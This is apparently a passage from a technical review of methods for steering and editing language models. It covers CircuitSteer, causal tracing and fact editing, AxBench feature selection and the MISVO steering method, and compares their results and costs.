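The toxicity differences between the first two rows are too small to mean much. Results varied so much from prompt to prompt that an average over 50 prompts is uncertain by nearly 0.03. The sycophancy scores are more precise, and the alignment condition improved them in both models. But in Llama, steering at one layer worked better than the full method and kept perplexity closer to normal. Saadatinia and colleagues conclude that every part of the method is necessary, but this holds only for sycophancy in Gemma.

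It is also unclear why alignment would help. A cosine of 0.10 is well above chance for vectors with this many dimensions, but it means an angle of 84 degrees. Two vectors of length 1 at that angle add up to a vector of length 1.48, compared with 1.41 for two at right angles, so features at the threshold hardly reinforce each other. The condition may work mainly by excluding pairs that point in opposite directions, or by selecting features that are better for some other reason.

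To check whether CircuitSteer's advantage came from steering at more layers, the researchers also applied ordinary steering vectors at the same four layers of Gemma. On toxic web text, these produced a larger fall than CircuitSteer (0.232 against 0.113) but stayed within the perplexity limits at only two of seven strengths, compared with all seven for CircuitSteer. On sycophancy, the ordinary vectors broke the limits at every nonzero strength. This suggests that CircuitSteer is easier to use safely, but the two kinds of vector may differ in length, so the same strength setting may have a larger effect with one than with the other.

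The lower limit on perplexity is lenient. It is a hundredth of the normal value, although very low perplexity can be a sign of repetitive text. In the table above, perplexity was 12% of normal for the full method's result on toxic web text in Llama.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Finding where a model does something may not reveal where to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed this for stored facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the name of a subject, such as a landmark, so that the model could no longer recall a fact about it. They then restored the original activations at one layer at a time to see which layer brought the fact back.

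Earlier researchers had used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit to replace a fact. Hase and colleagues edited different layers and found that the tracing results did not help identify the best MLP layer for this. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact. For one of these, tracing predicted success to some extent, but the choice of layer predicted it far better.

The best place to edit a fact can differ from the places tracing identifies, because tracing finds where the model carries the fact during recall, while an edit has to be made where new information can override the old. The work on closing parentheses found a similar mismatch, since amplifying some attention heads that mattered for the task was harmful.

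The result is about whole layers and permanent changes to weights, so a finer search might still help, especially one that looks for components with the right effect on the output. AxBench provides some evidence for this. When Wu and colleagues chose the autoencoder feature that best detected each concept, detection rose from 0.70 to 0.92 (0.5 is chance), but the steering score stayed about the same. The score nearly tripled when Arad and colleagues chose features by their effect on the output. The gains from training a predicted circuit also suggest that the choice of components can matter.

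However, Jørgensen and Hansen found that features chosen only by when they are active could also steer well, and that adding a test of their effect on the output helped only modestly. They used human tags and kept only the closest matches, so their features may have been the ones whose meaning and effect agree. An engineer can't count on such a match for every concept she needs, so testing the effect directly is safer.

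### Staying close to the original model

Another way to limit side effects is to penalise them while searching for an edit. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this without looking for a circuit. Its method, MISVO, adds a vector just before the output layer at each position of an answer. It generates a batch of answers, scores them, adjusts the vectors to favour the tokens in better answers, and repeats. It then returns the best answer it has found.

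The penalty is based on how much the vectors change the model's probabilities. At one position, it is approximately

cost = ½ × (variance of the logit changes, weighted by the original probabilities).

Adding the same amount to every logit incurs no penalty. Adding 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of ½ × 0.25, or 0.125. For a token with a probability of 0.001, the penalty is only about 0.0005. Two vectors of the same length can therefore incur very different penalties, whereas a penalty based only on length would be the same for both.

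On 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the change in probabilities from 162 to 48, measured as KL divergence summed over the answer. This did not make the answers worse as scored by a model trained to predict human preferences. The average score was slightly higher with the penalty (9.6) than without it (9.3).

Entesari and colleagues didn't test mathematical reasoning, but they did test programming. Their main rival was best-of-N, which draws the same number of answers from the unmodified model and keeps the one with the highest score:

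| Model | Best-of-N, tests passed | MISVO, tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 70.3% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.9% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.3% | 73.3% |

MISVO and best-of-N both used the test results to choose an answer, and Entesari and colleagues then reported those same results. A programmer without the tests couldn't have picked the winning answer, so this resembles the known-answer tests in arithmetic. The gains are also smaller than they look, because MISVO takes about twice as long. On preference prompts with the smallest model, it needed 49 seconds per prompt and 10.7 GB of memory, compared with 24 seconds and 3.7 GB for best-of-N. In the same time, best-of-N could have tried about 500 answers instead of 256.

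### What each method costs

| Method | What it needs in advance | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A written instruction | A slightly longer prompt |
| Fine-tuning | The weights and training examples (72 per concept in AxBench) | Little or none |
| Ordinary steering vector | Access to activations and two sets of examples | Adding one vector per token |
| CircuitSteer | The same, plus sparse autoencoders for several layers | Adding four or five vectors per token |
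| MISVO | Access to the output layer and a way to score answers | Generating 256 to 1,024 answers |
| Arithmetic neurons | Access to activations, solved problems and a search through the neurons | Changing 50 to a few hundred activations |
| Calculator | A program that recognises the calculation | One short computation |

Searching for a circuit can take little compute. Saadatinia and colleagues report that their search took about 38 seconds for 500 examples on Gemma-2-2B, using one GPU. This excludes training the autoencoders, which other groups had already released.

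Patching neurons one at a time takes much longer because the last 16 layers of Llama3-8B have about 229,000 of them, but gradient estimates can shorten the search. Either way, the search happens only once, so it could be worth the time if the circuit works on millions of later prompts, but probably not if it works on only one type of prompt.

Access is a bigger obstacle for most people. Anyone can write a prompt, but steering requires software that can change activations while the model runs. Customers who can use a commercial model only through its developer's interface usually can't do this.

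### Use in deployed systems

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Saadatinia and colleagues also ran CircuitSteer on Qwen3.5-27B, where it reduced toxicity more than ordinary multi-layer steering at three of four steering strengths. They didn't try larger models because there are no public sets of autoencoders covering several layers for models above 27 billion parameters.

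Today's strongest systems can already solve short sums or use a calculator, so their developers would gain little practical benefit from correcting such sums through neurons. None of the studies discussed here describes a product released with an edited circuit. Lindsey and colleagues intervened on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, but they did so to test their explanation of how it works.

Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to a model and think this makes it less useful in production. They consider it more useful for research, because it can confirm that a feature does what its label describes.
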